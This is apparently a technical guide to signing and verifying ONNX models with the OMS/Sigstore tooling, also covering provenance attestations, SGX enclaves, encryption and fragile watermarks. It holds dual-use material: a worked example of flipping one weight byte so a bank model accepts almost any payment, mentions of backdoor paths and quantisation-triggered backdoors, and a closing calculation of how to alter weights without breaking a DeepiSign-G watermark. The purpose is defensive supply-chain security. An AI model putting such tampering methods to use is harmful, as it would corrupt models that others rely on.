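The top prediction never changed in any of the 28 classifiers, and the differences affected only labels further down the ranking. For six of the affected architectures, the top-ten list differed on 0.02% of the images. The worst case was a version of ResNet-50, where it differed on 13%. In some object detectors, the boxes around objects moved, and their average overlap with the original boxes fell to about 85%, which could matter to a robot that has to avoid the object.

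Louloudakis and Rajan traced the label differences to two causes. The optimiser silently upgraded old models from version 3 of the file format to version 4, and the pass that should merge batch normalisation into the preceding operation sometimes left several extra nodes instead. They reported 15 bugs to the developers, 14 of them new. Schulz and colleagues cite the study as covering over 500 models, but the paper gives 130. The models used old operator sets, from 7 to 12, so the rates may not apply to recent exports. But the study is strong evidence that a valid signature on the original isn't enough reason to trust an optimised copy.

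ONNX Runtime has a separate optimiser, which rewrites the graph in memory while the model loads. The signed file doesn't change, so its signature still verifies even if an optimiser bug changes the model's results. The optimiser therefore needs testing too. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATEST, a tool that generates test models to search for optimisation bugs in ONNX Runtime and in TVM, another model compiler. A company that needs the running model to match the tested one can have ONNX Runtime save the optimised version, test and sign that file, and turn off further optimisation when loading it. The saved file may be tuned to one type of processor, so the company may need a separate signed file for each type it uses.

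## How do you sign and verify an ONNX model today?

A publisher puts model.onnx, its weight files and everything else the model needs into one folder, then runs a signing tool on the folder. The tool writes a small signature file, which the publisher distributes with the model. The main tool is model_signing, a free Python program from the Sigstore project that produces signatures in the OMS format. It treats every file as plain bytes, so it works on unmodified ONNX models.

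### From a folder to a signature file

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe an OMS signature as a list of files with their hashes and a digital signature over the whole list. With default settings, the tool builds it in five steps:

1. It computes the SHA-256 digest of each file in the folder.
2. It collects the file names and digests in a manifest.
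3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a common JSON format for claims about software.
4. It puts the statement in an envelope called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) and signs it.
5. It adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a Sigstore bundle. This is a JSON file, named model.sig by default.

Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could mix files from different signed sets. For example, an attacker could combine the bank's model.onnx from March with its weights.bin from April, and both signatures would be valid even though nobody had tested the combination. A manifest ties the two files together. According to CoSAI, separate digests also let the tool hash several files at once and let users check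 only the files they need.

Published descriptions disagree about where the file digests sit in the in-toto statement. The statement's subject identifies what the claim is about, and its predicate contains the claim. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the README for the October 2025 release, lists each file's path and digest in the subject, and *Sentry* (2025) describes a similar layout. But in Li (2025), *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, the verifier takes the file list from the predicate. In the project's GitHub issue *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean describes the subject as a single root digest for the whole model.

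The current layout has the root digest in the subject and the file list in the predicate. The README's sentence is probably a leftover, since it also appears in the README for version 0.3.0, and the notes for that version in Sigstore's *Releases* mention a new payload format. The fields are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| _type | marks the JSON as an in-toto statement |
| subject | name of the model and one root digest, computed from the digests of all the files |
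| predicateType | identifies the predicate as an OMS signature, version 1.0 |
| predicate: serialization | how the tool hashed the model, including the hash function and the ignored paths |
| predicate: resources | one entry per file, with its name, hash algorithm and digest |

Anyone can look at these fields in a real signature. The bundle stores the statement in Base64, a way of writing bytes as text, and this command, adapted from Red Hat's post, makes it readable:

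```
jq -r .dsseEnvelope.payload model.sig | base64 -d | jq .
```

The signature covers slightly more than the statement. DSSE puts a short header in front, so the signed bytes have this form:

DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json L statement

The number 28 is the length of the type name that follows it, and L is the length of the statement in bytes. These lengths determine where each part ends. Because the type is part of the signed data, nobody can present the statement as a different kind of document.

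To verify a model, the tool checks the signature and only then reads the manifest. It hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the manifest, and the model passes only if everything matches.

### Which files does the signature cover?

By default, the tool signs every file in the folder except Git's own files and the signature file, which can't contain its own digest. The publisher can also exclude other paths. Since release 1.1.0, the tool records the excluded paths in the signature, and the verifier skips them automatically. An attacker can therefore change anything at an excluded path without breaking the signature. If the bank excluded weights.bin to save time, its signature would not protect the weights. A careful user checks the list of excluded paths before relying on someone else's signature.

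An extra file in the folder makes verification fail, because the new manifest no longer matches the signed one. The option --ignore_unsigned_files, also from release 1.1.0, makes verification skip extra files. An ONNX loader won't open a stray file, since the signed model.onnx lists the weight files it uses. But an application may look for an optional file under a standard name, such as a tokenizer or configuration file, and an attacker could add one, so it is safer to leave the option off.

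*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tests an attack that works through templates and metadata files, which publishers often leave unsigned or change after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it before use prevents the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely do this.

Some extra files are legitimate, such as build records or test results that someone adds months after the release. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues that the model's signature shouldn't cover these files, because every addition to a shared record file would then invalidate the signature. But a signature that leaves them out doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted a record, so a user who depends on a particular record has to require it separately.

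The tool rejects symbolic links unless the user adds `--allow_symlinks`. This affects models in Hugging Face's download cache, which uses them. Copying the model to an ordinary folder is simpler than allowing links, and it also avoids problems with the onnx library, which does not follow them.

### Choosing a key

OMS doesn't prescribe one kind of key. The main options differ in what the publisher has to protect and what the verifier needs to know:

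| Method | The publisher protects | The verifier supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | a private key file | the public key |
| Certificate | a private key file | a trusted root certificate |
| Hardware key | a device and its PIN | the public key or a root certificate |
| Sigstore | a login account | the expected identity and login provider |

A plain key pair is the simplest option and works without an internet connection. It suits the bank if the same company signs and runs the model. With thousands of outside users, replacing the key becomes awkward because the publisher has to get the new one to every user by a trusted route.

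A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. The verifier keeps only the root certificate of the authority that issues certificates, so the publisher can change keys without sending anything new to users. However, the published verification commands don't include an option for the expected owner's name. If the root belongs to a large public authority, a signature by another of its customers might pass verification. The safest root is therefore one that issues certificates only to the publisher. Publishers can also issue their own certificates, but self-issued certificates have the same distribution problem as plain keys.

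A hardware key stays inside a device that signs on request, so a thief who copies the server's disk doesn't get it. But someone who controls the server may still be able to make the device sign an altered model. The Python tool works with devices that support PKCS #11, a standard interface for such devices. *Model Transparency Go*, by sampras343, offers a version in the Go language and lists suitable devices, from the small YubiKey to Amazon's CloudHSM service. Verification works the same way as for a key stored in a file.

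### Signing with a login account

Sigstore removes the need to keep a private key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes its parts, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* applies them to models. Signing works like this:

1. The tool creates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a short-lived token confirming the account.
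3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, a public log that only allows additions, records the signature and the certificate.
6. The tool stores the certificate and a proof of the log entry in the bundle.

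Users can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid.

The log also helps publishers find signatures that they didn't authorise. According to the README, signers should monitor it for their own identity. The log reveals an unauthorised signature only after it is made, and only if someone is watching, so Sigstore overstates the protection when it writes that monitoring stops a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name.

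Because the log is public, it also reveals the signer's account, which may be an email address. A company that doesn't want this can run a private copy of Sigstore or use one of the other key types.

The most important part of verification is stating whose signature to expect:

```
model_signing verify bank-model --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$IDENTITY" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

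Anyone with a free GitHub account can make a valid Sigstore signature. If an attacker changes weights.bin, signs the folder with their own account and replaces model.sig, the signature is valid, every digest matches and the log entry is genuine. Only comparing the signer's identity with the expected one exposes the attack, so the tool has no default identity.

The login provider matters too, because two providers could each vouch for the same email address. In Li's example, the publisher signs through GitHub, so verification fails if the user specifies Google.

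As with a public key, users have to get the expected identity through a channel the attacker doesn't control. CoSAI recommends that an organisation list the identities it accepts in a policy.

The identity can also belong to an automated process. For GitHub's build service, it includes the organisation, the repository, the workflow file and the branch. This is usually better for a company than an employee's address, because it stays the same when someone leaves and a signature from an experimental branch won't match. But anyone who can change the workflow on the main branch can sign a model.

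### Changing one byte of the weights

The bank's model makes a good test. The folder bank-model contains model.onnx and weights.bin. The bank creates a key pair and signs the folder:

```
openssl genpkey -algorithm EC -pkeyopt ec_paramgen_curve:P-256 -out key.priv
openssl pkey -in key.priv -pubout -out key.pub
model_signing sign key bank-model --private_key key.priv --signature model.sig
```

These commands keep the private key outside bank-model. If it were inside, the tool would sign it along with the model, and the bank might publish it by accident. (The model_signing commands follow the README for release 1.1.1. A later README in securesign's *Model Transparency* spells the options with hyphens, as in --private-key.)

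The file list in the signed statement has two entries:

```json
"resources": [
  {"name": "model.onnx",  "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "<64 digits>"},
  {"name": "weights.bin", "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "<64 digits>"}
]
```

The bank then verifies the folder:

```
model_signing verify key bank-model --signature model.sig --public_key key.pub
```

The tool reports that verification succeeded. Now an attacker changes a single byte:

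```python
with open("bank-model/weights.bin", "r+b") as f:
    f.seek(99)
    f.write(b"\x40")
```

Bytes 96 to 99 hold the first number in B2, 0.01, stored as 0A D7 23 3C. Replacing 3C with 40 raises the number's exponent by 8, which multiplies it by 2^8 = 256 and gives 2.56. For the input (1, 1, 1), the network's first output rises from 0.531 to about 0.935, and it now stays above 0.928 for any input, so the bank may accept almost every payment.

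When the bank runs the verification command again, the signature on the manifest is still valid, because model.sig hasn't changed. But the new digest of weights.bin differs from the signed one, so verification fails. In release 1.1.0 and later, the error message includes details of the mismatch.

The attacker could try other changes:

| Change after signing | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| edit weights.bin and put its new digest in model.sig | fails | the signature doesn't match the edited statement |
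| edit weights.bin and sign the folder with another key | fails | the bank checks with its own public key |
| delete or rename weights.bin | fails | a signed file is missing |
| add a file | fails by default | the file is not in the manifest |
| edit a file in the .git folder | passes | the tool ignores Git's files |

Anyone who automates this check should try at least one failing case. In version 1.0, the command-line tool had a bug that made it report success even when verification failed. Release 1.0.1 fixed this.

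The tool also accepts a single file, so the bank has to take care to sign the whole folder and not just model.onnx.

### NVIDIA's signed catalogue

NGC is NVIDIA's catalogue of models and other software. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes there in the OMS format since March 2025. The example in its post is an ONNX model, a reduced version of DashCamNet, which detects objects in pictures from dashboard cameras. The user downloads the model and its signature with separate commands:

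```
MODEL="nvidia/tao/dashcamnet:pruned_onnx_v1.0.5"
ngc registry model download-version "$MODEL"
ngc registry model download-version-signature "$MODEL"
```

The user then downloads NVIDIA's public certificate, saves it as cert.pem and verifies the model:

```
model_signing verify certificate <model folder> \
  --signature <signature file> --certificate_chain cert.pem
```

The command in NVIDIA's post omits the word "certificate" after "verify". Release 1.1.1 defaults to Sigstore if the user doesn't name a method, so the command as printed probably fails in that release.

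NVIDIA uses Sigstore's file format but signs with its own certificate, so verifying a model doesn't involve specifying a login identity or checking the public log. The result is reliable only if the user has the right certificate. In NVIDIA's example, the certificate comes from the company's own servers, as the model does, so a regular user should check it once against a copy from another source and keep it.

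NGC's website marks signed models with a badge, and its command-line tool lists which models have a signed version. Neither the badge nor the list checks the copy on the user's disk.

NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could change the model before publication. NVIDIA's signature also identifies only NVIDIA, even on models from other companies. For example, the post shows the badge on a copy of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. Users can confirm that NVIDIA published this copy, but they have to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original.

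### How long does signing take?

The time needed to sign a model depends mostly on reading and hashing its files, because creating the signature takes very little time. Sigstore's *Model Signing*, the page for version 0.3.0 of the tool, gives times from a single run on two machines. The large one had 48 virtual processors (AMD EPYC 7B12) and 200 GB of memory, and the small one had two (Intel Xeon, 2.2 GHz) and 4 GB. The parallel method splits files into 1 GB pieces and hashes them at the same time.

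| Model | Size | Large machine | Large machine, parallel | Small machine | Small machine, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOP | 215 MB | 1.2 s | 1.0 s | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| BERT | 3.3 GB | 5.0 s | 1.6 s | 23.4 s | 22.7 s |
| Falcon-7B | 14 GB | 12.2 s | 2.1 s | 124 s | about 120 s |

Verification took about as long as signing. On the large machine, the parallel method processed Falcon-7B at 6.7 GB per second. It barely helped on the small machine, where the model didn't fit into the 4 GB of memory and the disk was probably the bottleneck.

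These times are old. The repository for Sigstore's *Model Transparency* (2023) dates from August 2023, and its README already contained part of the table by April 2024. Newer versions of the tool may be faster or slower.

The table also includes an ONNX model, roberta-base-11, listed at only 8K. RoBERTa-base has about 125 million weights, which take up roughly 500 MB as 32-bit numbers, so the tool can't have signed the real model. It probably signed a pointer from Git LFS (Large File Storage), which ONNX's model collection uses. Git LFS stores large files outside the repository and replaces each one with a pointer, a text file of about 130 bytes. Many disks allot space in blocks of 4 KB, so a folder containing one pointer could show up as 8K. This is unconfirmed, and the file could have been something else, such as a saved web page. The row still gives a measure of the fixed overhead, about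 one second per signature.

A signature over a pointer would protect the model only indirectly. The pointer contains the real file's SHA-256 digest and size, so a user would have to verify the pointer and then compare the real file with that digest. Git LFS makes this comparison when it downloads the file, but it doesn't detect if someone swaps the file on disk later. Verifying the complete model with model_signing would fail, because the signed digest is the pointer's.

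Publishers can make this mistake too if they clone a model repository without installing Git LFS. The tool signs the pointers like any other files and reports success, but checking the file sizes before signing can reveal the problem.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025) consider ordinary hashing too slow for very large models. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, they estimate that a CPU needs several minutes to hash 100 GB and can need tens of minutes for 1 TB. They propose hashing on the GPU, which usually runs such models, and report that this cuts the time for 100 GB to seconds.

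The paper's CPU estimates are not very consistent. Elsewhere, it estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours. That is 500 TB at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, and at that rate 100 GB would take only 36 to 72 seconds. Sigstore's parallel method was even faster on its large machine.

The paper also reports that the GPU hashes a gigabyte in under a millisecond, which is possible only for data already in the GPU's memory. It lists the speed of the connection to the GPU as 32 GB per second, so transferring 100 GB takes at least three seconds. A GPU is fast because it hashes many pieces at once and combines the results in a hash tree. The root of that tree is not the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the publisher would have to sign the root as well.

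Spoczynski and Melara also criticize CPU hashing because an attacker could change a model after the CPU has checked it but before the GPU runs it. This gap is real, but their sample PyTorch code doesn't close it, since it hashes the model file and then reopens the file to load the weights. Both work at Intel, and their full design relies on Intel hardware features that they list as future capabilities.

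Hashing time is a minor concern for most ONNX models. A 100 MB image classifier should take about a second to sign. Hashing time may matter more if a company verifies a large model every time it starts a new server.

### Who signs models and who checks them?

NGC has the clearest public commitment to signing. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026) still describes all the models NVIDIA publishes there as signed with OMS.

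The evidence for Kaggle, Google's site for data science, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that its developers integrated OMS into Kaggle, but then calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In the design it describes, authors upload models as usual and the site signs them automatically under the uploader's identity, so authors don't have to learn a new tool. But Kaggle would both confirm the uploader's identity and make the signature, so an attacker who controlled Kaggle could sign altered models in anyone's name. Authors could prevent this by signing their models before uploading them.

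Hugging Face didn't sign uploaded models when ralphbean wrote about the naming of signatures in an issue whose number suggests that it dates from after October 2025. ralphbean added that the OMS developers planned to discuss signing with Hugging Face, which may have introduced it since. Either way, publishers can upload their own model.sig file beside the model, and users can verify it without the site's help.

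Companies can also check signatures when they deploy a model. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for its signing product introduce a Model Validation Operator, which checks models in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers. The tool in securesign's repository can sign a model stored as a container image, a package format for such systems, and check that local files match the signed image.

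*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) proposes adding OMS verification to a Kubernetes model server, between downloading a model and loading it. The operator would specify the expected digest, key or identity. Servers without internet access would use keys or certificates, because they couldn't reach Sigstore's public services. In a warning-only mode, the server would report a failed check but still start the model. This mode is meant for a limited period while a company adds signatures to its existing models, and the paper stresses that it gives no protection.

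No ONNX loader is known to verify OMS signatures itself. The function onnx.load doesn't look for a model.sig file, and ONNX Runtime has no documented option to check one. The application has to do it before loading the model:

```python
import model_signing
import onnxruntime as ort

model_signing.verifying.Config().use_elliptic_key_verifier(
    public_key="key.pub"
).verify("bank-model", "model.sig")

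session = ort.InferenceSession("bank-model/model.onnx")
```

If a file doesn't match, verify raises an error and the program never reaches the last line. (The README for release 1.1.1 mistakenly uses signing.Config() in this example, and securesign's copy corrects it.) The check should run as close to loading as possible, so that an attacker has little time to change the files in between.

### Simpler tools

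tensor-man, a program that Rust Digger, a directory of software in the Rust language, lists in version 0.4.2, has one advantage over model_signing for ONNX. It finds the external data that a model refers to and includes it automatically, so a publisher is less likely to forget weights.bin. It hashes each file with BLAKE2b, joins the digests and signs the result with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm. According to this description, the signed text contains the digests but no file names, which OMS does protect. tensor-man also has its own signature format, so users need the same program to verify the model.

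A publisher can get much of the same protection with two general-purpose programs that many Linux systems already include:

```
sha256sum model.onnx weights.bin > SHA256SUMS
gpg --detach-sign SHA256SUMS
```

The first command writes a manifest and the second signs it. The user checks the signature with `gpg`, then runs `sha256sum -c SHA256SUMS` to check the files against the manifest. This is enough for a small team that already exchanges GPG keys. But the comparison ignores files that aren't in the manifest. `gpg` also accepts a valid signature from any key the user has imported, so the user still has to check that the right person signed the manifest.

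## What can attestation, encryption and watermarks add to a signature?

A valid OMS signature shows the bank that a particular contractor signed exactly these files. It doesn't show which training checkpoint the files came from or which model a rented server has in memory, and it leaves the weights readable. Build attestations can record where the files came from, runtime attestation can show what a server has loaded, and encryption can hide the weights. Researchers have also tried to store an integrity check in the weights as a watermark.

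### Recording how a model was made

CoSAI sorts signed claims about a model into three types:

- integrity: model X has this digest
- provenance: process P produced model X from inputs I
- property: model X has some property, such as a score on a test

Each claim ends with "as attested by identity A", because it is worth only as much as the party who signed it. An OMS signature makes an integrity claim. A build attestation makes a provenance claim, usually in the SLSA format. Google (2023) described SLSA provenance as a signed record of how a build platform produced an artifact, including all the inputs. Like an OMS signature, it is an in-toto statement, but with a different predicate. For an export to ONNX, its main parts are:

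| SLSA field | Content |
|---|---|
| subject | digest of the exported model |
| buildType and externalParameters | the process and its settings |
| resolvedDependencies | digests of the checkpoint, the export script and the libraries |
| builder | the service that ran the export |

The repository for Sigstore's signing tool includes a proof of concept for generating provenance. GitHub's build service or Google Cloud trains a small image classifier, saves it in a TensorFlow or PyTorch format and generates a provenance statement. The same approach would work for ONNX, since the statement needs only a digest of the output.

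### From checkpoint to compiled engine

Suppose the bank trains its network in PyTorch and exports it to ONNX. A contractor then quantises the model and compiles it with TensorRT, which produces a file called an engine. Each step has its own signed statement. The digests here are invented and shortened to four digits:

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | data 1d07, code 88e2 | checkpoint.pt 51c0 | bank |
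| Export | checkpoint.pt 51c0 | model.onnx a94e | bank |
| Quantisation | model.onnx a94e, sample payments 6f3b | model-int8.onnx 7b12 | contractor |
| Compilation | model-int8.onnx 7b12 | model.engine e3d8 | contractor |

The bank checks the chain backwards. It hashes the engine, gets e3d8 and looks for a statement with that output. If the signature is valid and the bank accepts this signer for this step, it takes the input digest, 7b12, and looks for the statement with 7b12 as its output. It continues until it reaches its own training data. The bank needs only the statements, not the intermediate files. If a model has separate weight files, the digest has to cover those too, so ralphbean proposes using the root digest of the whole model as the subject of every attestation.

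Without the quantisation statement, the bank still knows that its own service exported a94e and that the contractor compiled 7b12, but not that 7b12 came from a94e. The contractor may have quantised an older model by mistake, or someone may have added a backdoor path to the graph before quantisation.

The bank can sometimes confirm that 7b12 was made from a94e by quantising a94e again with the same tool, settings and sample payments. If the process is deterministic, the result has the digest 7b12. Repeating the last step, compiling the engine, is a less reliable check because TensorRT times several implementations of each operation on the GPU and keeps the fastest. Two untampered builds of the same model can therefore differ, so the bank may have to compile the engine itself.

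SLSA's levels also apply to one build at a time. A contractor could compile the engine at Build Level 2 from an ONNX file with no provenance, so the bank has to check each step in the supply chain separately.

Even a complete chain of attestations consists of claims, and it doesn't prove that each step was safe. If the contractor's quantiser contains malicious code, the statement still records the correct digests before and after the step. But the statement also identifies the tool, so once someone discovers the problem, the bank can find every model that the bad version processed. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast interview with Mihai Maruseac, the head of its AI working group, describes a plan to automate such searches with GUAC, a program that collects these statements. If someone marks a dataset as unusable, GUAC would list all the models trained on it.

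### Ingredients, test results and missing records

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. ralphbean lists training datasets, foundation models and software dependencies as typical entries. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also record the parent of a derived model. But quantisation adds few entries, so the inventory for model-int8.onnx would look much like the one for model.onnx. The bank needs the build attestation to learn how model.onnx was turned into model-int8.onnx.

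Other parties can add statements later. In ralphbean's example, a company's security team downloads a model, verifies the publisher's statements and signs a summary of the result. A quality team then signs its test results. Before loading the model, the production server requires valid statements from both teams, so it doesn't have to repeat all the earlier checks. For the bank, a test result for a94e would not count for 7b12.

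CoSAI recommends a new signature for every derived model and describes three levels of maturity. A company first signs its models as opaque files, then links each model's signature to those of the models it was built on, and finally adds structured records that software can check against the company's policy.

CoSAI also expects companies at different levels to trade models. A bank at the highest level will have suppliers who only sign files, so it needs a rule for missing records. The rule should list the records that must accompany each supplier's models, because an attacker could delete a record to make a model look like one from a less advanced supplier.

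### What OMS tools supported in 2026

In September 2025, CoSAI expected future releases of the OMS library to add signed provenance. Maruseac's July 2026 interview gives the latest public account of the plans. According to OpenSSF, an OMS signature file could hold only one predicate, so a model with a long history would need tens of files beside its weights. Maruseac said the format should be able to include, for example, the claim that model B is a quantised version of model A.

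The working group wants to put all the statements in one file, and version 2 of the tool can't come out until that is done. An early proposal used a text file with one signature per line. Maruseac pointed out that anyone can delete a line and that some tools won't understand every kind of statement. Version 1.2 was due "soon", and version 2 had no date.

The 2026 tools can sign and verify each of the bank's four files, but they don't link the files together. A publisher who wants those links has to create SLSA statements with other software, and the recipient has to write a program to follow them from file to file.

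### A proposed format for quantisation records

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a single chain from training data to individual answers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. This individual submission, dated March 31, 2026, expired on October 2, and no newer version was known in early December, so it has no standing as a standard.

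Its most useful idea for ONNX is a quantisation record that contains the digests of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool. The record also lists the largest rounding error and the mean squared rounding error for each layer, and a verifier should reject the model if these errors exceed a set limit. In the earlier example, quantisation moved the two numbers in B2 by 0.0022 and 0.0035. If someone had changed 0.01 to 5 during the conversion, the error would have been 4.99, far above any sensible limit.

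The limit can fail to stop one threat that the draft lists, a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantisation. An attacker can prepare the full-precision weights so that ordinary rounding brings out the bad behaviour, so all the errors look normal. A verifier who doesn't have both models also has to trust the signer's error figures.

For full-precision models, the draft hashes only the weight arrays, so it would miss a backdoor path added to an ONNX graph.

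Sharif criticises SPDX and CycloneDX for recording a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. The criticism applies to unsigned documents, but a publisher can sign a document in either format as an in-toto statement.

### Measuring what a server has loaded

The chain of statements ends with a file, so if the bank rents a server, it also wants evidence that the server runs this file. Some processors can provide this through a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the rest of the machine, including its administrator, can't read or change. In SGX, Intel's best-known version, this area is called an enclave.

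The bank checks a remote enclave through a process called remote attestation:

1. The server loads a program into the enclave, and the processor hashes the code and data as they go in. The result is called a measurement.
2. The bank sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The enclave produces a report with the measurement and the random number, signed with a key tied to the processor.
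4. The bank checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificates.
5. It compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The bank can work out the expected value independently from its own copy of the program. *SeSeMI* (2024), a paper on a system for running models in enclaves, mentions this as part of what makes SGX attestation useful.

The measurement covers only what was in the enclave at the start. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) describes attestation as a check of the code and data immediately after initialisation. A model server usually reads its models after it starts. In that case, attestation confirms which loader is running but not which model it has loaded, because a server running the bank's original model has the same measurement as one running the version with 5 in B2.

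A developer can include the model in three ways:

- Put the model in the initial contents of the enclave. The measurement then covers it, but every new version of the model needs a new expected value.
- Put the model's digest or the publisher's public key in the program, and make the program refuse anything that doesn't match. With a public key, the publisher can update the model without changing the measurement.
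- Let the program hash the model after loading it and add the digest to the signed report. The bank then decides whether to accept that digest.

All three depend on checking the bytes inside the enclave. If the server verifies model.sig outside the enclave and then passes the model file in, its administrator can swap the file between the two steps.

### InferONNX: an ONNX server in an enclave

In *InferONNX*, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis (2025) built a server that runs ONNX models inside an SGX enclave. A model's owner uploads it over an encrypted connection. The server encrypts the model with AES-256-GCM, stores it on the ordinary disk and keeps the key in a table under the model's ID. When a client sends an input and an ID, the server reads the encrypted model into the enclave, decrypts it and runs it with Tract, a small engine written in Rust.

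They chose ONNX partly for security. A compiled model is a program, and a malicious one could leak the client's data even from inside an enclave, whereas an ONNX file contains no code of its own.

Once a model is uploaded, the design protects it well. If the server's administrator changes the encrypted file, decryption fails. But the paper describes no check of a publisher's signature or an expected digest when the model arrives. Anyone with valid login details could upload the bank's altered model, and the server would encrypt it, store it and run it inside protected memory.

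Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis mention remote attestation only as a way for the server to check clients that also run in enclaves. Clients also need to check the server, since an ordinary program could imitate it. SGX supports this, so a company using InferONNX could add it. The company could also build its public key into the server to verify each model's signature on arrival.

InferONNX saves memory by splitting each model into parts that run one after another, which complicates signature checking. The researchers split the models because enclaves on their test machine, which had a desktop processor from 2017, could use about 100 MB, and the server's own software took up 59 MB of that. The largest model, EfficientNet V2, takes up 451 MB on disk and was split into 77 parts.

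The publisher's signature on model.onnx doesn't match any of these parts. In the paper's text, the model's owner uploads parts that are already split, but in its overview diagram the server splits the model. A server that receives the whole model can check the original signature and then split the model inside the enclave. If it receives 77 parts, it needs a new signature over all of them and their order. Otherwise an attacker could leave out or replace a part.

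The protection also slows models down. With models already in memory, SGX made the largest one 3.65 times slower. Reading and decrypting a large model from disk for every request multiplied the time by a further 3.84 to about 6.2. Splitting large models then made them 2.64 to 4.04 times faster than loading them whole. Newer versions of SGX allow much larger enclaves, but according to the paper they protect only partially against physical attacks, which is a drawback if the bank distrusts the server's owner.

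### Hiding the weights

Encryption keeps the weights secret from anyone without the key, but it doesn't necessarily protect them from changes, as the earlier counter mode example showed.

Authenticated encryption adds a tag that depends on the key and on every encrypted byte. AES-GCM, which InferONNX uses, combines counter mode with a 16-byte tag. If someone flips the sign bit of a weight, the tag no longer matches and the program rejects the file. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, as with other keyed authentication codes.

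| Method | Hides the weights | Who can detect a change | Proves the publisher to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter mode alone | yes | nobody, reliably | no |
| AES-GCM | yes | holders of the secret key | no |
| OMS signature | no | anyone with the right public key or identity | yes |
| OMS signature on the model, then AES-GCM | yes | holders of the secret key | yes, to anyone who gets the decrypted files |

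Signing before encrypting, as in the last row, is practical because the publisher signs the readable files once and can then encrypt them with a different key for each customer. After decryption, every customer has the same model and can verify it with the same model.sig. If the publisher signed only the encrypted file, each customer's copy would need a separate signature, and the decrypted model would have none.

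### Releasing the key only to approved software

Encrypting a model on a rented server is of little use if the server's administrator can read the key. The bank can avoid this by keeping the key elsewhere and sending it only to an enclave that passes attestation. Lee and Vahldiek-Oberwagner (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple*, combined encrypted model parameters with remote attestation to run unmodified PyTorch programs in SGX. In general, releasing a key works like this:

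1. The bank encrypts the model with AES-GCM and puts the encrypted copy on the rented server.
2. The enclave starts and creates a temporary key pair. Its signed report includes a digest of the temporary public key.
3. The bank's key service checks the report and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. The service encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key, so only that enclave can read it.
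5. The enclave decrypts the model and checks the tag.

If the administrator patches the loader to copy out the weights, the measurement changes and the service sends no key. The arrangement also protects the model's integrity, because an administrator without the key can't make a replacement model that passes the tag check.

This works only if the approved program rejects models from other sources. A program that also accepts unencrypted files, or creates a new key for any file someone uploads, can pass attestation and still run the attacker's model. The bank must therefore review what the program does before adding its measurement to the list. The bank must also trust the processor. The 2019 study of enclaves mentions that attacks have extracted secrets through side effects such as timing, and it assumes that countermeasures work.

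### Checks hidden in the weights

Most model watermarks help owners prove that a copy is theirs, so they are designed to survive changes. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026), for example, uses watermarks to trace several contributors through a chain of derived language models. A fragile watermark is instead designed to break as soon as someone changes the weights.

*DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) hides a message and its hash in each layer of an image classifier. The method converts the weights into frequency components, as image compression does, and replaces the two lowest bits of some minor components. A verifier with the secret key reads the message back and checks it against the hash. The researchers tested four networks against two forms of poisoning and ordinary fine-tuning. All three broke the mark, and between 46% and 71% of the hidden bits came out wrong. (Random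 bits would be wrong about half the time.) Adding the mark didn't change accuracy, which stayed at 67.71% on ImageNet, for example.

*DeepiSign-G* (Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text models and used a faster transform. The method shuffles the weights into blocks of up to 2,048 and hides a bit in about 1% of each block's components. In a face recognition model, a single batch of malicious training corrupted 48.9% of the hidden bits before the model had learned the backdoor. In a text classifier, the figure was 28.24%, which was still enough to detect the change.

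These attacks changed many weights without trying to preserve the mark. The formulas in *DeepiSign-G* suggest that a careful attacker could do better, even without the key. Changing one weight by Δ moves every component in its block up or down by the same amount, Δ/√2048. The method rounds the components to whole units and hides bits only in the lowest four binary digits. A shift by a multiple of 16 units leaves those digits as they were. With units of 10⁻⁷, as in an example in the paper, the attacker can therefore change a weight in steps of

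16 × 10⁻⁷ × √2048 ≈ 0.0000724

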